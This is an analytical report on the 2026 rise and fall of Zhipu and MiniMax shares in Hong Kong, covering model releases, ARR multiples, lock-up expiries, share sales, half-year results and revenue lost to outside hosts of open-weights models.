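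GLM-5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, compared with 200,000 for its predecessor, and ranked second for building web pages on Code Arena, according to Caixin's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). Code Arena ranks models by blind comparisons of their work. Only Anthropic's Fable 5, which nobody could use, ranked higher. On FrontierSWE, a test of long software projects, GLM-5.2 scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about one percentage point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's subscription cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*.

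Tom's Hardware adds that Zhipu reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, US export controls threatened Zhipu's next model less than investors had feared, although Zhipu still didn't have enough chips to serve all its customers.

Hong Kong investors could first react on Monday 15 June. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% that morning and closed up 32.8% at HK$1,457, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026). The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America had raised their bets on Chinese AI because they expected cheap, open models to win customers that Anthropic could no longer serve.

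Zhipu probably couldn't win many customers directly from Fable 5. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, were still available. The order was more important as a warning that a foreign business could lose access to an American model within hours. A business that keeps its own copy of GLM-5.2 avoids that risk, but under the MIT licence it doesn't have to pay Zhipu.

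Zhipu's market value rose by about HK$585 billion, or US$75 billion, between 12 and 22 June. At Anthropic's ARR multiple, that increase would require US$3.7 billion of extra ARR, about 15 times the API platform's ARR in March. Zhipu was already short of computing power, so it could not soon have served enough new customers to add that much revenue.

Other news may have contributed to the rise. Zhipu was preparing a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and on 17 June its application moved to the final stage of pre-listing checks, 11 days after it registered. On 18 June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie replied on social media that it wouldn't take that long. Zhipu's shares rose 26% that day. Huxiu treats the exchange as a turning point in how investors saw the company, but so much happened that week that it is hard to know how much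 Tang's reply added.

### Few shares and many expected buyers

Only 17.35 million Zhipu shares, or 3.9% of the company, could be traded during this rally. That number had risen from 11.7 million when the underwriters used their option to take extra shares. At the close on 22 June the tradable shares were worth about HK$42 billion (US$5.4 billion), and an investor who wanted 1% of Zhipu would have had to buy about a quarter of them.

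Tian cited market data showing that Zhipu's shares rose 84% in one month while investors traded only about 12% of the stock. He estimated that tens of billions of Hong Kong dollars of trading had added hundreds of billions to the company's market value. He warned that the reverse could happen once more shares came onto the market.

Zhipu had also joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, so funds that track the index had to buy the stock whatever its price. It had joined Stock Connect too, which lets investors in mainland China buy Hong Kong shares. Pan Helin, an economist, told National Business Daily that traders widely expected mainland investors to be the next large group of buyers. That expectation can raise the price before those investors buy, because traders buy shares to sell to them later.

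A small float makes price changes larger in either direction. MiniMax had a float of only about 5%, and its shares fell by more than half between March and June. As Wallstreetcn's *智谱万亿，该重估MiniMax了* argues, a single model release, billing change or new ranking could move either company's price far more than it would with a larger float.

### Why MiniMax fell behind

MiniMax released M3, its new flagship model, on 1 June. It charged about twice as much for M3 as for its previous model, M2.7, and changed the billing rules of its subscription plan without warning. Subscribers found they could use the service much less for the same money, and many complained. MiniMax's shares opened 7% higher that day and closed 15% lower. About a week later the company permanently halved M3's price, bringing it close to M2.7's.

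Zhipu had raised its prices in stages and kept its customers. Wallstreetcn attributes the different reactions partly to MiniMax tying its increase to a model launch and giving no notice. Huxiu sees the price cut as proof that MiniMax had less pricing power. Both explanations are plausible, but customers angered by the surprise might have accepted the same price with a few weeks' warning, so the episode is weak evidence of what M3 was worth to them.

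The dispute also came too late to explain most of the divergence. MiniMax's shares had been falling since March, and the difference between the two companies' market values was already HK$450 billion by the evening of M3's release, according to another Wallstreetcn article. It was about HK$880 billion on 22 June.

A change in what investors valued explains the earlier part better. In January they had liked MiniMax's fast-growing consumer apps. By spring, Anthropic's revenue had shown how much businesses would pay for programming tools and agents, and investors had begun ranking labs by their models' programming scores. The DoNews column *智谱VS Minimax，是Anthropic PK OpenAI的中国投影* compares Zhipu to Anthropic and MiniMax to OpenAI, because Zhipu and Anthropic sell mainly to businesses while MiniMax and OpenAI rely more on consumers. The comparison also fits the order of their valuations, since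 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI just as Zhipu had overtaken MiniMax. But Anthropic was worth only 13% more than OpenAI, while Zhipu was worth more than five times as much as MiniMax.

The technical difference was also much smaller than the difference in value. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%, M3 59.0% and GPT-5.5 58.6%. GLM-5.2 led M3 more clearly, by 51 points to 44, on a broader index from the research firm Artificial Analysis.

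Investors had other reasons to avoid MiniMax. Large companies could copy its apps or undercut them, and foreign governments could restrict them. MiniMax didn't break down its ARR by product, and Tian thought investors paid less for its shares because they couldn't tell which product would make money. Many expected early investors to sell when lock-ups expired in July, and Tian thought this explained most of MiniMax's low valuation.

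MiniMax's falling share price also made a mainland listing harder. Because the company is registered in the Cayman Islands and already listed in Hong Kong, it needed either a market value of RMB200 billion or official recognition that its technology was among the best in the world. Huxiu put MiniMax's value at about RMB150 billion and described a cycle in which a lower share price made a Shanghai listing less likely, which pushed the price down further.

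Wallstreetcn argues that investors had overreacted and were assigning almost no value to MiniMax's video business. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that MiniMax's gross margin was 60% to 70% on API access to its video, speech and other non-text models, compared with about 40% on text. It also notes that Kuaishou was seeking a US$15 billion valuation for its rival video generator, Kling.

MiniMax looked expensive next to Kling, and cheap only next to Zhipu. Kling had an ARR of about US$500 million, so a valuation of US$15 billion would be 30 times ARR. MiniMax was valued at about 165 times ARR on 22 June. Even after its fall, MiniMax was valued at 314 times its 2025 revenue, up from 177 times in January.

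### A justified revaluation or a bubble

The best argument for Zhipu's price is that Anthropic's January valuation also looked expensive until the company's revenue caught up. Anthropic expected a second-quarter operating profit of US$559 million on revenue of US$10.9 billion, according to Huxiu's *智谱万亿了，DeepSeek还会远吗？* (2026), an article about whether Zhipu's valuation was a bubble. If Anthropic could grow that fast and make money, a Chinese lab with similar products might too.

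For Zhipu's multiple to fall from 557 to Anthropic's 21 with no change in its share price, the API platform's ARR would have to grow about 27-fold. That would take eight months at the early 2026 growth rate of 50% a month, or nearly five years if ARR doubled every year. Huxiu also assumes annual doubling but estimates that reaching a multiple of 20 would take about six years, which is somewhat too long on its own figures.

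The disagreement is almost entirely about which of those growth rates was closer to the truth. Growing at 50% for eight more months would have required computing power that Zhipu didn't have. Its customers could also easily switch to a competitor. Wallstreetcn calculates that GLM-5.2 matched the programming ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 204 days after that model's release, and it expects Zhipu's lead to be similarly brief. Software can automatically check whether a program works, so any lab with enough chips can create millions of programming exercises and train on them. MiniMax had not been known for programming before its M3 model, which came within about three points of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro.

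Zhipu's price was even higher relative to its gross profit. If the API platform still had its 2025 margin of 18.9%, buyers on 22 June were paying about US$1,600 for each dollar of Zhipu's yearly gross profit, compared with US$215 in January. Higher API prices had probably improved the platform's margin since 2025, but even at a margin of 50%, buyers would have been paying about US$850.

The lottery-ticket argument had also become harder to make. In January, a buyer of Zhipu shares needed to believe that the company had a 2.6% chance of becoming as valuable as Anthropic. By 22 June, that had risen to 14%, and Anthropic's valuation had nearly tripled.

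Some investors thought the American valuations were inflated as well. Michael Burry, the fund manager known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, doubted that Anthropic's business was worth nearly US$1 trillion. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater said investors were pricing OpenAI as a monopoly, which it wasn't yet. If they were right, Zhipu's valuation was harder to defend, because its supporters justified it by comparing the company with Anthropic.

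Pan told National Business Daily that Zhipu's price certainly contained some bubble, even though he expected index funds and mainland investors to support it. The evidence suggests he was right about the bubble, because nothing known about Zhipu's revenue changed enough in five trading days to justify more than doubling its value. Still, its business had improved a great deal since January, and a much higher price than HK$116.20 was reasonable.

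A high share price could still help Zhipu's business, even if the shares were overpriced. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (24 June 2026) reported that the company was considering selling several billion dollars of stock. At the 22 June closing price, new shares equal to 2% of the company would have raised about HK$21 billion for computing power and research, more than four times what its January offering raised. But they would also have increased the number of tradable shares by half, so Zhipu might not have been able to sell them all at that price.

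## July to October 2026: both shares lose most of their value

Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June 2026 and had lost 84% of that value four months later. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares fell below HK$160 in October, almost 90% below their March peak and, for the first time, below their January offering price of HK$165.

| 2026 | Zhipu share price (HK$) | Below its peak | MiniMax share price (HK$) | Below its peak |
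|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June, close | 2,046 | 31% | 427 | 68% |
| 8 July, close | 1,825 | 39% | 363 | 73% |
| 9 July, close | 2,032 | 32% | 297 | 78% |
| 10 July, close | 1,640 | 45% | 269 | 80% |
| 27 August, midday | – | – | 314 | 76% |
| 22 October | 483 | 84% | 162 | 88% |
| 26 October, close | 506 | 83% | 176 | 87% |

The October share prices are estimates, calculated by dividing each company's market value by its number of shares.

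On 26 October Zhipu was worth about US$30.2 billion and MiniMax US$7.9 billion, according to Huxiu's *从Anthropic招股书，再看智谱和MiniMax的增长、估值和长期叙事* (2026). As a percentage of Anthropic's valuation in its latest funding round, Zhipu had fallen from 14% in June to 3.1%, and MiniMax from 2.6% to 0.8%. Zhipu was back near its January level of 2.6%, while MiniMax was at about a fifth of the 4.0% at which it started the year.

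On 22 October, MiniMax's shares were below their offer price, but its market value was HK$56.6 billion, up from HK$51 billion at its January listing. The company had issued more shares since then, which accounts for the difference.

### The July lock-up expiries

Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors became free to sell on 8 July. Bao's *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元* reports that they held 25.68 million shares, or 5.8% of the company. Nearly half of those shares belonged to a fund that Huxiu traced to a Beijing state-owned financial group and thought unlikely to sell. Investors with almost 70% of the newly tradable shares had said they would keep them. Zhipu's share price fell nearly 10% during the day, then recovered to close 13% higher.

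MiniMax's lock-up expired the next day and covered about six times as many shares. Huxiu had expected 46.44% of the company to become tradable, while Caixin's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026) gives about 153 million shares, or more than 48%. An exchange filing from 10 July, MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026), puts the total number of shares at 313.6 million, which would make 153 million shares 48.8% of the company. Investors had previously been able to trade only about 17 million shares, so the free float grew tenfold.

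Cornerstone investors owned 16.5 million of the 153 million shares. The rest belonged to people and funds that had backed MiniMax before it listed and had agreed not to sell for six months. Huxiu expected these holders to sell because most were financial investors with large gains. But Zhipu's cornerstone investors also had large gains. They had paid HK$116.20 a share and could sell at nearly 16 times that price on 8 July, while MiniMax's cornerstone investors had little more than doubled their money.

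The number of newly tradable shares that no investor had promised to keep probably better explains the different reactions. More than 80% of MiniMax's cornerstone and earlier investors had also said they would keep their shares. If those investors owned 80% of the newly tradable stock, about 31 million shares were still uncommitted, nearly twice the old float. At Zhipu the equivalent figure was about 8 million, less than half the old float.

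MiniMax's shares rose as much as 9.6% on 9 July before closing 18% lower. At about midday, Cailianshe's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026) reported that Hong Kong's AI stocks were rising again, with Zhipu up 15% and MiniMax up 4%. Zhipu finished the day about 11% higher, so MiniMax did 29 percentage points worse than its closest rival. Sales of MiniMax's newly tradable stock, or fear of them, can almost certainly explain that difference, which a general fall in AI shares can't.

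This comparison is much less useful for explaining MiniMax's longer decline, because looking only at 9 July misses the earlier selling. Investors had known the expiry date since January, and anyone worried about it could have sold weeks before. Caixin was already writing about the approaching expiries on 12 June, when both shares had nearly halved in two weeks.

Zhipu is also an imperfect benchmark because it had its own lock-up expiry and share sale that week. On 10 July it fell 19.3% and MiniMax fell 9.7%, so the same method applied one day later would make MiniMax look stronger. Other newly listed companies also faced lock-up expiries. Lock-ups on HK$873 billion of Hong Kong shares were due to end in the second half of 2026, 168% more than a year earlier, according to Shanghai Securities News. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) cites Stevan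 Tam of the broker Fulbright Financial, who said that investors would want to lock in profits and that large sales of new shares could add to the pressure.

Huxiu calculated in June that a further 12.44% of MiniMax's shares, or about 39 million, were due to become tradable in October. The share price fell below the offer price that month.

### The sales of new shares

Both companies sold new stock within two days of their lock-up expiries. Zhipu began its sale right after its shares rose 13% on 8 July. It offered 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 and sold them all at the lowest price, 13% below that day's close. The sale raised HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion), according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314.11亿港元* (2026). Zhipu raised seven times as much as in its January offering and gave up only 4.25% of the company.

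MiniMax announced its share sale before trading opened on 10 July. It sold 35.6 million shares, 10.2% of the enlarged company, at HK$268 each, which was 9.9% below the previous close. It also issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. These pay no interest, and their holders can take their money back in July 2027 or exchange the bonds for shares at HK$335. Together the two deals raised HK$16 billion, or about US$2 billion. More than 100 institutions took part and ordered seven times the amount on offer, according to 金融界's *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考！后者市值较最高点已蒸发80%* (2026).

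Both share prices then fell to around the level of these sales. On 10 July, MiniMax closed within HK$1 of HK$268, and Zhipu closed at HK$1,640. Few investors will pay much more for a stock when the company has just sold a large block of it at a discount.

The same day, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, wrote to staff that he would take no pay until the company achieved artificial general intelligence. He also promised to give employees 4% of the company over four years, out of his own shares.

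After these sales investors could trade roughly 63 million Zhipu shares, or 13% of the company, and 206 million MiniMax shares, or 59%.

Zhipu sold new shares at a very good time. At its price on 26 October, it would have had to issue three times as many to raise the same amount. By then, the investors who bought at HK$1,588 had lost about 68%, while those who bought MiniMax's new shares had lost 34%. Zhipu's high share price, which had looked hard to justify in June, let it raise enough money for several years of research at the expense of the buyers.

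MiniMax's financing was less secure. With the shares at HK$176, no bondholder would want to exchange bonds for stock at HK$335. Unless the share price nearly doubles by July 2027, MiniMax will have to repay about US$830 million, or roughly 40% of what it raised.

### The half-year results

MiniMax published its results for the first half of 2026 on 26 August, and Zhipu published its own on 31 August. The table's figures for Zhipu come from Li (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and those for MiniMax come from Bu (2026), *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. The cash figures come from Huxiu's October article on Anthropic's prospectus.

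| First half of 2026 | Zhipu (RMB million) | MiniMax (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 | 117 |
| Revenue growth | 400% | 283% |
| API and platform share of revenue | 86.5% (2025: 15.2%) | 63.4% (2025: 30.3%) |
| Gross margin | 26.4% (2025: 50.0%) | 17.9% (2025: 12.1%) |
| Research spending | 2,131 | 297 |
| Net loss | 2,072 | 358 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,964 | 293 |
| Cash used in operations | 3,374 | 318 |

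The percentages for 2025 are for the first half of that year. MiniMax's API and platform share includes its other services for businesses.

Each company took in more revenue in six months than in all of 2025, and each had changed its main business. Zhipu's API platform revenue rose to RMB825 million from RMB29 million a year earlier, while its revenue from installing general-purpose models on customers' own systems fell 55%, to RMB67 million. Zhipu far exceeded Zhang Peng's goal of getting half its revenue from the API. At MiniMax, revenue from API access and business services grew eightfold to US$74 million, while revenue from consumer apps only doubled, to US$43 million. Investors had bought MiniMax in January for its fast-growing apps, but it now competed directly with Zhipu.

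Zhipu's gross margin fell by almost half because more of its revenue came from API access, which has a lower margin than on-premise work. The API margin itself rose from −0.4% to 24.6%, which Zhipu attributed to higher prices, greater use and an 80% fall since January in the cost of processing each token. If both businesses' margins had stayed at their early 2025 levels, the new revenue mix would have cut Zhipu's overall margin to about 8%.

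Even so, the results disappointed analysts, who had expected revenue of RMB1.35 billion and gross profit of RMB338 million, according to 金融界's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026). Zhipu's revenue was 29% below forecast and its gross profit 26% below, although its operating loss was smaller than expected.

Investors reacted better to MiniMax's results. Its shares were up 3.6% at midday on 27 August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026). Much of the narrowing in net loss came from accounting charges. Excluding those charges, share awards and listing costs, MiniMax's loss more than doubled.

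Both companies were still using far more cash than they earned. Zhipu's operations used RMB3.50 for each renminbi of revenue, and MiniMax's used US$2.70 for each dollar. MiniMax's outflow averaged US$53 million a month, nearly twice the US$28.1 million planned in its prospectus. At these rates, the July share sale would pay for about four years of Zhipu's operations. MiniMax's fundraising would last about three years, or less than two if it has to repay the bonds.

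### ARR rises while the shares fall

Both companies were already selling more than their half-year figures showed. Zhipu's ARR reached US$1 billion in July, 15 times its January level, according to KrASIA. One investor said nobody had expected this before the end of the year. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported that it was US$1.6 billion by the end of August. MiniMax's ARR passed US$800 million in August.

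| | Zhipu, 22 June | Zhipu, 26 October | MiniMax, 22 June | MiniMax, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (US$ billion) | 137 | 30.2 | 25 | 7.9 |
| Latest ARR (US$ million) | 246 (March) | 1,600 (August) | 150 (February) | 800 (August) |
| ARR multiple | 557 | 19 | 165 | 10 |

Zhipu's value fell by more than three-quarters while its ARR grew more than sixfold between the two figures in the table, so the whole decline came from a lower ARR multiple. The same is true of MiniMax. The June multiples are based on old ARR figures, but dividing Zhipu's June value by its July ARR still gives a multiple of 137, seven times its October multiple.

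Zhipu's ARR is hard to reconcile with its accounts. An ARR of US$1.6 billion means about RMB900 million a month, more than the RMB825 million the API platform earned in the entire first half. The March ARR of RMB1.7 billion implied RMB142 million a month. If that had kept growing by 50% a month, the platform would have earned about RMB1 billion from April to June alone, which is also more than its revenue for the full six months.

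Huxiu concludes that most of the growth came after June, which is plausible because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Zhipu may also have counted some sales in its ARR before it could record them as revenue, as can happen when customers pay for a subscription in advance. Investors could not tell from the half-year accounts which explanation was right, so some may have given the August figure less weight.

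### The plans to list in Shanghai

Zhipu hoped to raise RMB15 billion from its planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Caixin, and was applying under rules for loss-making companies. By late June it was in the final pre-listing checks, while MiniMax had only registered its plan.

The fall in MiniMax's share price left the company unable to use the simpler of its two routes to a Shanghai listing. By 26 October MiniMax was worth about RMB54 billion, far below the RMB200 billion that route required. It could still seek official recognition of its technology, a route that requires a market value of only RMB20 billion.

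Zhipu still qualified but needed the money less. Its July share sale had raised the equivalent of about RMB27 billion, nearly twice what it wanted to raise in Shanghai. A mainland listing would have given it access to investors who can't easily buy Hong Kong shares. Neither plan supported the share prices much in the autumn, although Huxiu had written in June that the prospect of a Shanghai listing was helping to keep Zhipu's valuation high.

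### Why the shares fell

The growing supply of shares clearly hurt MiniMax on 9 July, but it can't be the main reason for the decline. MiniMax had already lost 73% of its peak value before the lock-up expired. Between 10 July and 22 October its shares fell another 40%, while Zhipu's fell 71%. If supply had been the main cause, MiniMax should have fallen further than Zhipu, because investors could trade more than half of MiniMax's stock but only about an eighth of Zhipu's.

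Scarcity may still have mattered, because Zhipu's tiny float had probably pushed its price further above a reasonable level than MiniMax's, so it had further to fall once the float grew. Traders also knew that another 178 million listed Zhipu shares, nearly three times the number already trading, would become tradable in January 2027, and some probably sold before then.

Huxiu attributes the fall in MiniMax's shares below their offer price to price competition. It blames the price war for the drop in MiniMax's gross margin from 29.7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and uses the halving of M3's price as its example. But that cut came in June, so it affected less than one of the six months, and the first-half margin was still higher than a year earlier. The explanation fits Zhipu even less well, because Zhipu's average API price had doubled since January while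 its API margin rose.

Competition may have worried investors more than it had so far hurt the companies' finances. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weights model that reportedly ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall intelligence. This ended Zhipu's lead among open models after about a month. Anthropic had also restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, which removed one of the reasons for June's excitement. Zhipu later introduced a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price. Investors had good reason to doubt that Zhipu would keep raising prices for years.

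A wider fall in AI valuations probably explains only a small part of the losses. Huxiu's article says that investors were reassessing AI companies everywhere, and that some had cut the valuation they expected for Anthropic's listing by 25%, from US$2 trillion to US$1.5 trillion. The lower figure is still far above the US$965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round. Expected valuations are much weaker evidence than share prices, but they would have to be badly wrong for a sector-wide decline to explain a fall of more than 80%.

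The simplest remaining explanation is that the shares had been far too expensive. FunTalk, a Chinese business column, argued this about Zhipu on 1 July, when the company was still worth close to HK$1 trillion. It said that AI companies whose methods the whole industry adopts, such as DeepSeek, might deserve valuations of 50 to 100 times revenue, while those that install AI for individual customers usually get 10 to 20 times. FunTalk put Zhipu in the second group, partly because on-premise deployment had supplied 74% of its 2025 revenue.

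FunTalk was right about the price, but the half-year results two months later showed that it was wrong about the business. Zhipu now earned nearly all its money from API access, which can grow much faster than installation work.

Zhipu's growth after June strengthens the case that it was overvalued. The optimists' argument depended on its ARR continuing to grow by about 50% a month. It grew by about 45% a month from March to August, almost as fast as they needed, but the shares still lost most of their value. At Anthropic's June multiple of 21 times ARR, Zhipu's August ARR would have made it worth about US$34 billion, close to its actual value on 26 October. To justify its June price at that multiple, Zhipu would have needed an ARR of US$6.5 billion, four times its August ARR.

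## What researchers found in September and October 2026 about revenue, margins and multiples

While the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax were falling, two research groups studied how much money China's AI companies made. Rhodium Group published *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, on 17 September 2026, and Epoch AI published *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, on 6 October. Both found that the main Chinese developers together earned about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhodium also found that investors were paying more per dollar of revenue for two unlisted Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, than for either OpenAI or Anthropic.

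### A tenth of the American revenue

Rhodium put the Chinese developers' latest ARR at a total of US$10.7 billion, compared with US$105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also puts the revenue of six Chinese firms at about 10% of that of the two American labs.

Rhodium's figures in the table come from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), and Epoch AI's come from Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a detailed summary of the study.

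| ARR (US$ billion) | Rhodium | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Zhipu | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1 |

The two columns differ only on DeepSeek. Both groups probably relied on the same disclosures and press reports, so the second study does little to confirm the first. Rhodium's six Chinese figures add up to US$10.5 billion, which leaves US$0.2 billion for smaller developers or rounding.

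ByteDance's figure is the largest of the Chinese companies' and one of the least certain. Zhang reports that ByteDance earned only about US$221 million from selling access to its models in 2025 and had recently raised its 2026 target to US$4 billion, exactly the ARR both groups give. If they used the target, more than a third of the Chinese total was revenue ByteDance only hoped to earn.

Some sources put Zhipu's ARR at US$1.6 billion and others at US$1.8 billion. The lower figure covers its API platform in August, and the higher one is what Zhipu told investors, according to China Money Network. The higher figure is probably slightly more recent. Zhipu's ARR had been growing by about 45% a month, and at that rate it would rise from US$1.6 billion to US$1.8 billion in ten days. On-premise sales are too small to explain the difference, because at their first-half rate they would add less than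 US$40 million a year. Timing affects the whole table, since its figures come from different months.

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover model access, one of five sources of income Epoch AI identifies. The others are consumer apps, custom systems for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income from cloud computing and advertising. Indirect income can be large. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in US$1.82 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of US$7.3 billion, or three times the ARR in the table. ByteDance's video model, Seedance, has made short online dramas very cheap to produce. Studios released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, and they advertise them on ByteDance's app Douyin.

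China's AI industry as a whole therefore earned more than a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned from AI. Zhipu and MiniMax have no large older business that benefits from AI, so they depend on what people pay for their models and apps.

### The ARR multiples

Rhodium calculated that investors paid US$21 per dollar of ARR for Anthropic, US$34 for OpenAI, US$50 for Moonshot and US$163 for DeepSeek.

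Rhodium seems to have calculated the two American multiples by comparing each company's valuation with its revenue from about the same time, which is a reasonable way to measure what investors paid. Anthropic's May valuation of US$965 billion was 21 times its May ARR of US$47 billion, and OpenAI's March valuation of US$852 billion was 34 times an ARR of US$25 billion. Applying those multiples to the newer ARRs in the table would value each company at about US$1.36 trillion, far more than in its last funding round. Both companies had much higher revenue by September, but their latest valuations were still from the spring.

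The next table divides each company's value by the latest ARR available. It gives Zhipu two rows because its share price changed so much.

| | Value (US$ billion) | ARR (US$ billion) | ARR multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 26 October | 7.9 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Anthropic, May valuation | 965 | 65 | 15 |
| Zhipu, 26 October | 30.2 | 1.6 | 19 |
| OpenAI, March valuation | 852 | 40 | 21 |
| Moonshot, August valuation | 50 | 1 | 50 |
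| Zhipu, 10 July | 98 | 1.0 | 98 |
| DeepSeek, September valuation | 74 | 0.5 | 148 |

DeepSeek's multiple is the least certain. Using Epoch AI's figure of US$1 billion for DeepSeek's ARR, it falls to 74, still the highest of any unlisted lab here. Zhipu's multiple went from almost twice Moonshot's to less than half of it in fifteen weeks.

### Whether the stock market caused the high multiples

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised US$2 billion in May at a valuation of US$20 billion, according to Crossing the River's *Who Has the Hardest Fist in China's AI Valuation Race?*. By August investors valued it at about US$50 billion. DeepSeek's first outside funding round reportedly valued it at US$51.5 billion in May, and its valuation had reached US$74 billion by September.

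Neither company had sold shares to the public, so a tiny free float and index-fund buying can't have directly set these valuations. Professional investors negotiating in private were also willing to pay 50 times ARR or more, which suggests that Zhipu's high multiple did not come from the stock market alone and that many investors expected Chinese labs to grow very fast.

The timing weakens this argument. Late in 2025, before Zhipu listed, private investors weren't paying more for a dollar of its revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's. Moonshot's valuation rose from about US$4 billion at the end of 2025 to US$50 billion in August 2026, according to Huxiu, and much of that increase came while Zhipu's shares were rising sharply or just after. Within about a week in May, Moonshot closed its round, DeepSeek's reported valuation reached US$51.5 billion, and Zhipu's shares jumped 37% in a day,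 taking its market value to US$65.7 billion.

Private investors often hope to sell after a listing, so they will pay more for a stake in a lab if similar shares are expensive in Hong Kong. Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing by early September, hoping to raise about US$3 billion, and DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai. Their private valuations are therefore not independent evidence of what a Chinese lab is worth.

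The American boom probably pushed up both kinds of price. A Caixin cover story that Global Neighbours reposted describes investors who cared less about current profits and were increasingly ready to price AI companies on the chance that a few winners would become global infrastructure. Investors who value OpenAI this way may well value Moonshot and Zhipu the same way.

DeepSeek is also a poor comparison because its investors were mostly paying for its researchers and future models. It began as a research lab funded by its founder's hedge fund and was only starting to become a business. Dividing its valuation by its small revenue gives a very large multiple that is little help in judging how investors value revenue.

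Moonshot is the better comparison, although its headline valuation probably overstates its value. If the average overstatement of 48% that Gornall and Strebulaev found in American startups applied, its fair value would be US$34 billion, or 34 times ARR. That is well above the multiple investors were paying for Anthropic, which suggests that a fast-growing Chinese lab could get a high multiple without being listed. But it is far too low to explain Zhipu's price in June, when the company was worth 137 times the ARR it would reach a month later.

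Moonshot's success also hurt Zhipu. Fortune (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. By late October Zhipu traded at 19 times ARR, while Moonshot's valuation of 50 times ARR dated from August. Moonshot probably could not have sold shares in Hong Kong at that price.

### Open weights and lost revenue

Companies that use Anthropic's Claude have to buy access from Anthropic or from a cloud company that pays Anthropic. But cloud companies can install free open-weights models such as GLM-5.2 on their own computers and sell access to them. According to Huxiu, Rhodium found that these hosts usually pay the Chinese developers no licence fee.

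A host can also charge less than the developer because it has to cover the cost of running the model but not the much larger cost of creating it. It can profit at a price that would leave the developer unable to pay for its next model.

Epoch AI tracked how other companies hosted and undercut Zhipu on GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model that Zhipu released on 26 August. Zhipu had first tested it anonymously as Ox Alpha, and developers were enthusiastic, according to Fortune (2026). Zhipu published the weights on the same day it began selling access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach many companies' models through one API. Other hosts were offering the model within hours. There were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Zhipu.

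| GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter | Change over 20 days |
|---|---|
| Zhipu's share of the model's tokens | From 88% to 22% |
| Total daily use of the model | Up 17% |
| Daily tokens that Zhipu processed | Down 70% |

These figures are consistent with each other. Zhipu ended up with a quarter of its former share of a market that was 17% larger, and 0.25 × 1.17 is about 0.29, a fall of roughly 70%. If Zhipu ended the half-price launch offer during those weeks, its own price rise would account for some of the loss. But the pattern is similar for GLM-5, which Zhipu had released in February. Outside hosts handled about 75% of GLM-5's tokens on OpenRouter in the 24 hours before 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*.

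The model stayed popular. It was the second most used on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October, with 12.2 trillion tokens, as Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported. Zhipu charged US$0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, a year of such weeks would bring in

12.2 million × US$0.15 × 52 ≈ US$95 million

if Zhipu served every request, and about US$21 million if it served 22% of them. The estimate is rough because output tokens cost more and repeated text costs less. Even so, the missing US$74 million is only about 4% of Zhipu's ARR. Lost sales on OpenRouter can't explain much of a gap of more than US$90 billion between the Chinese and American totals.

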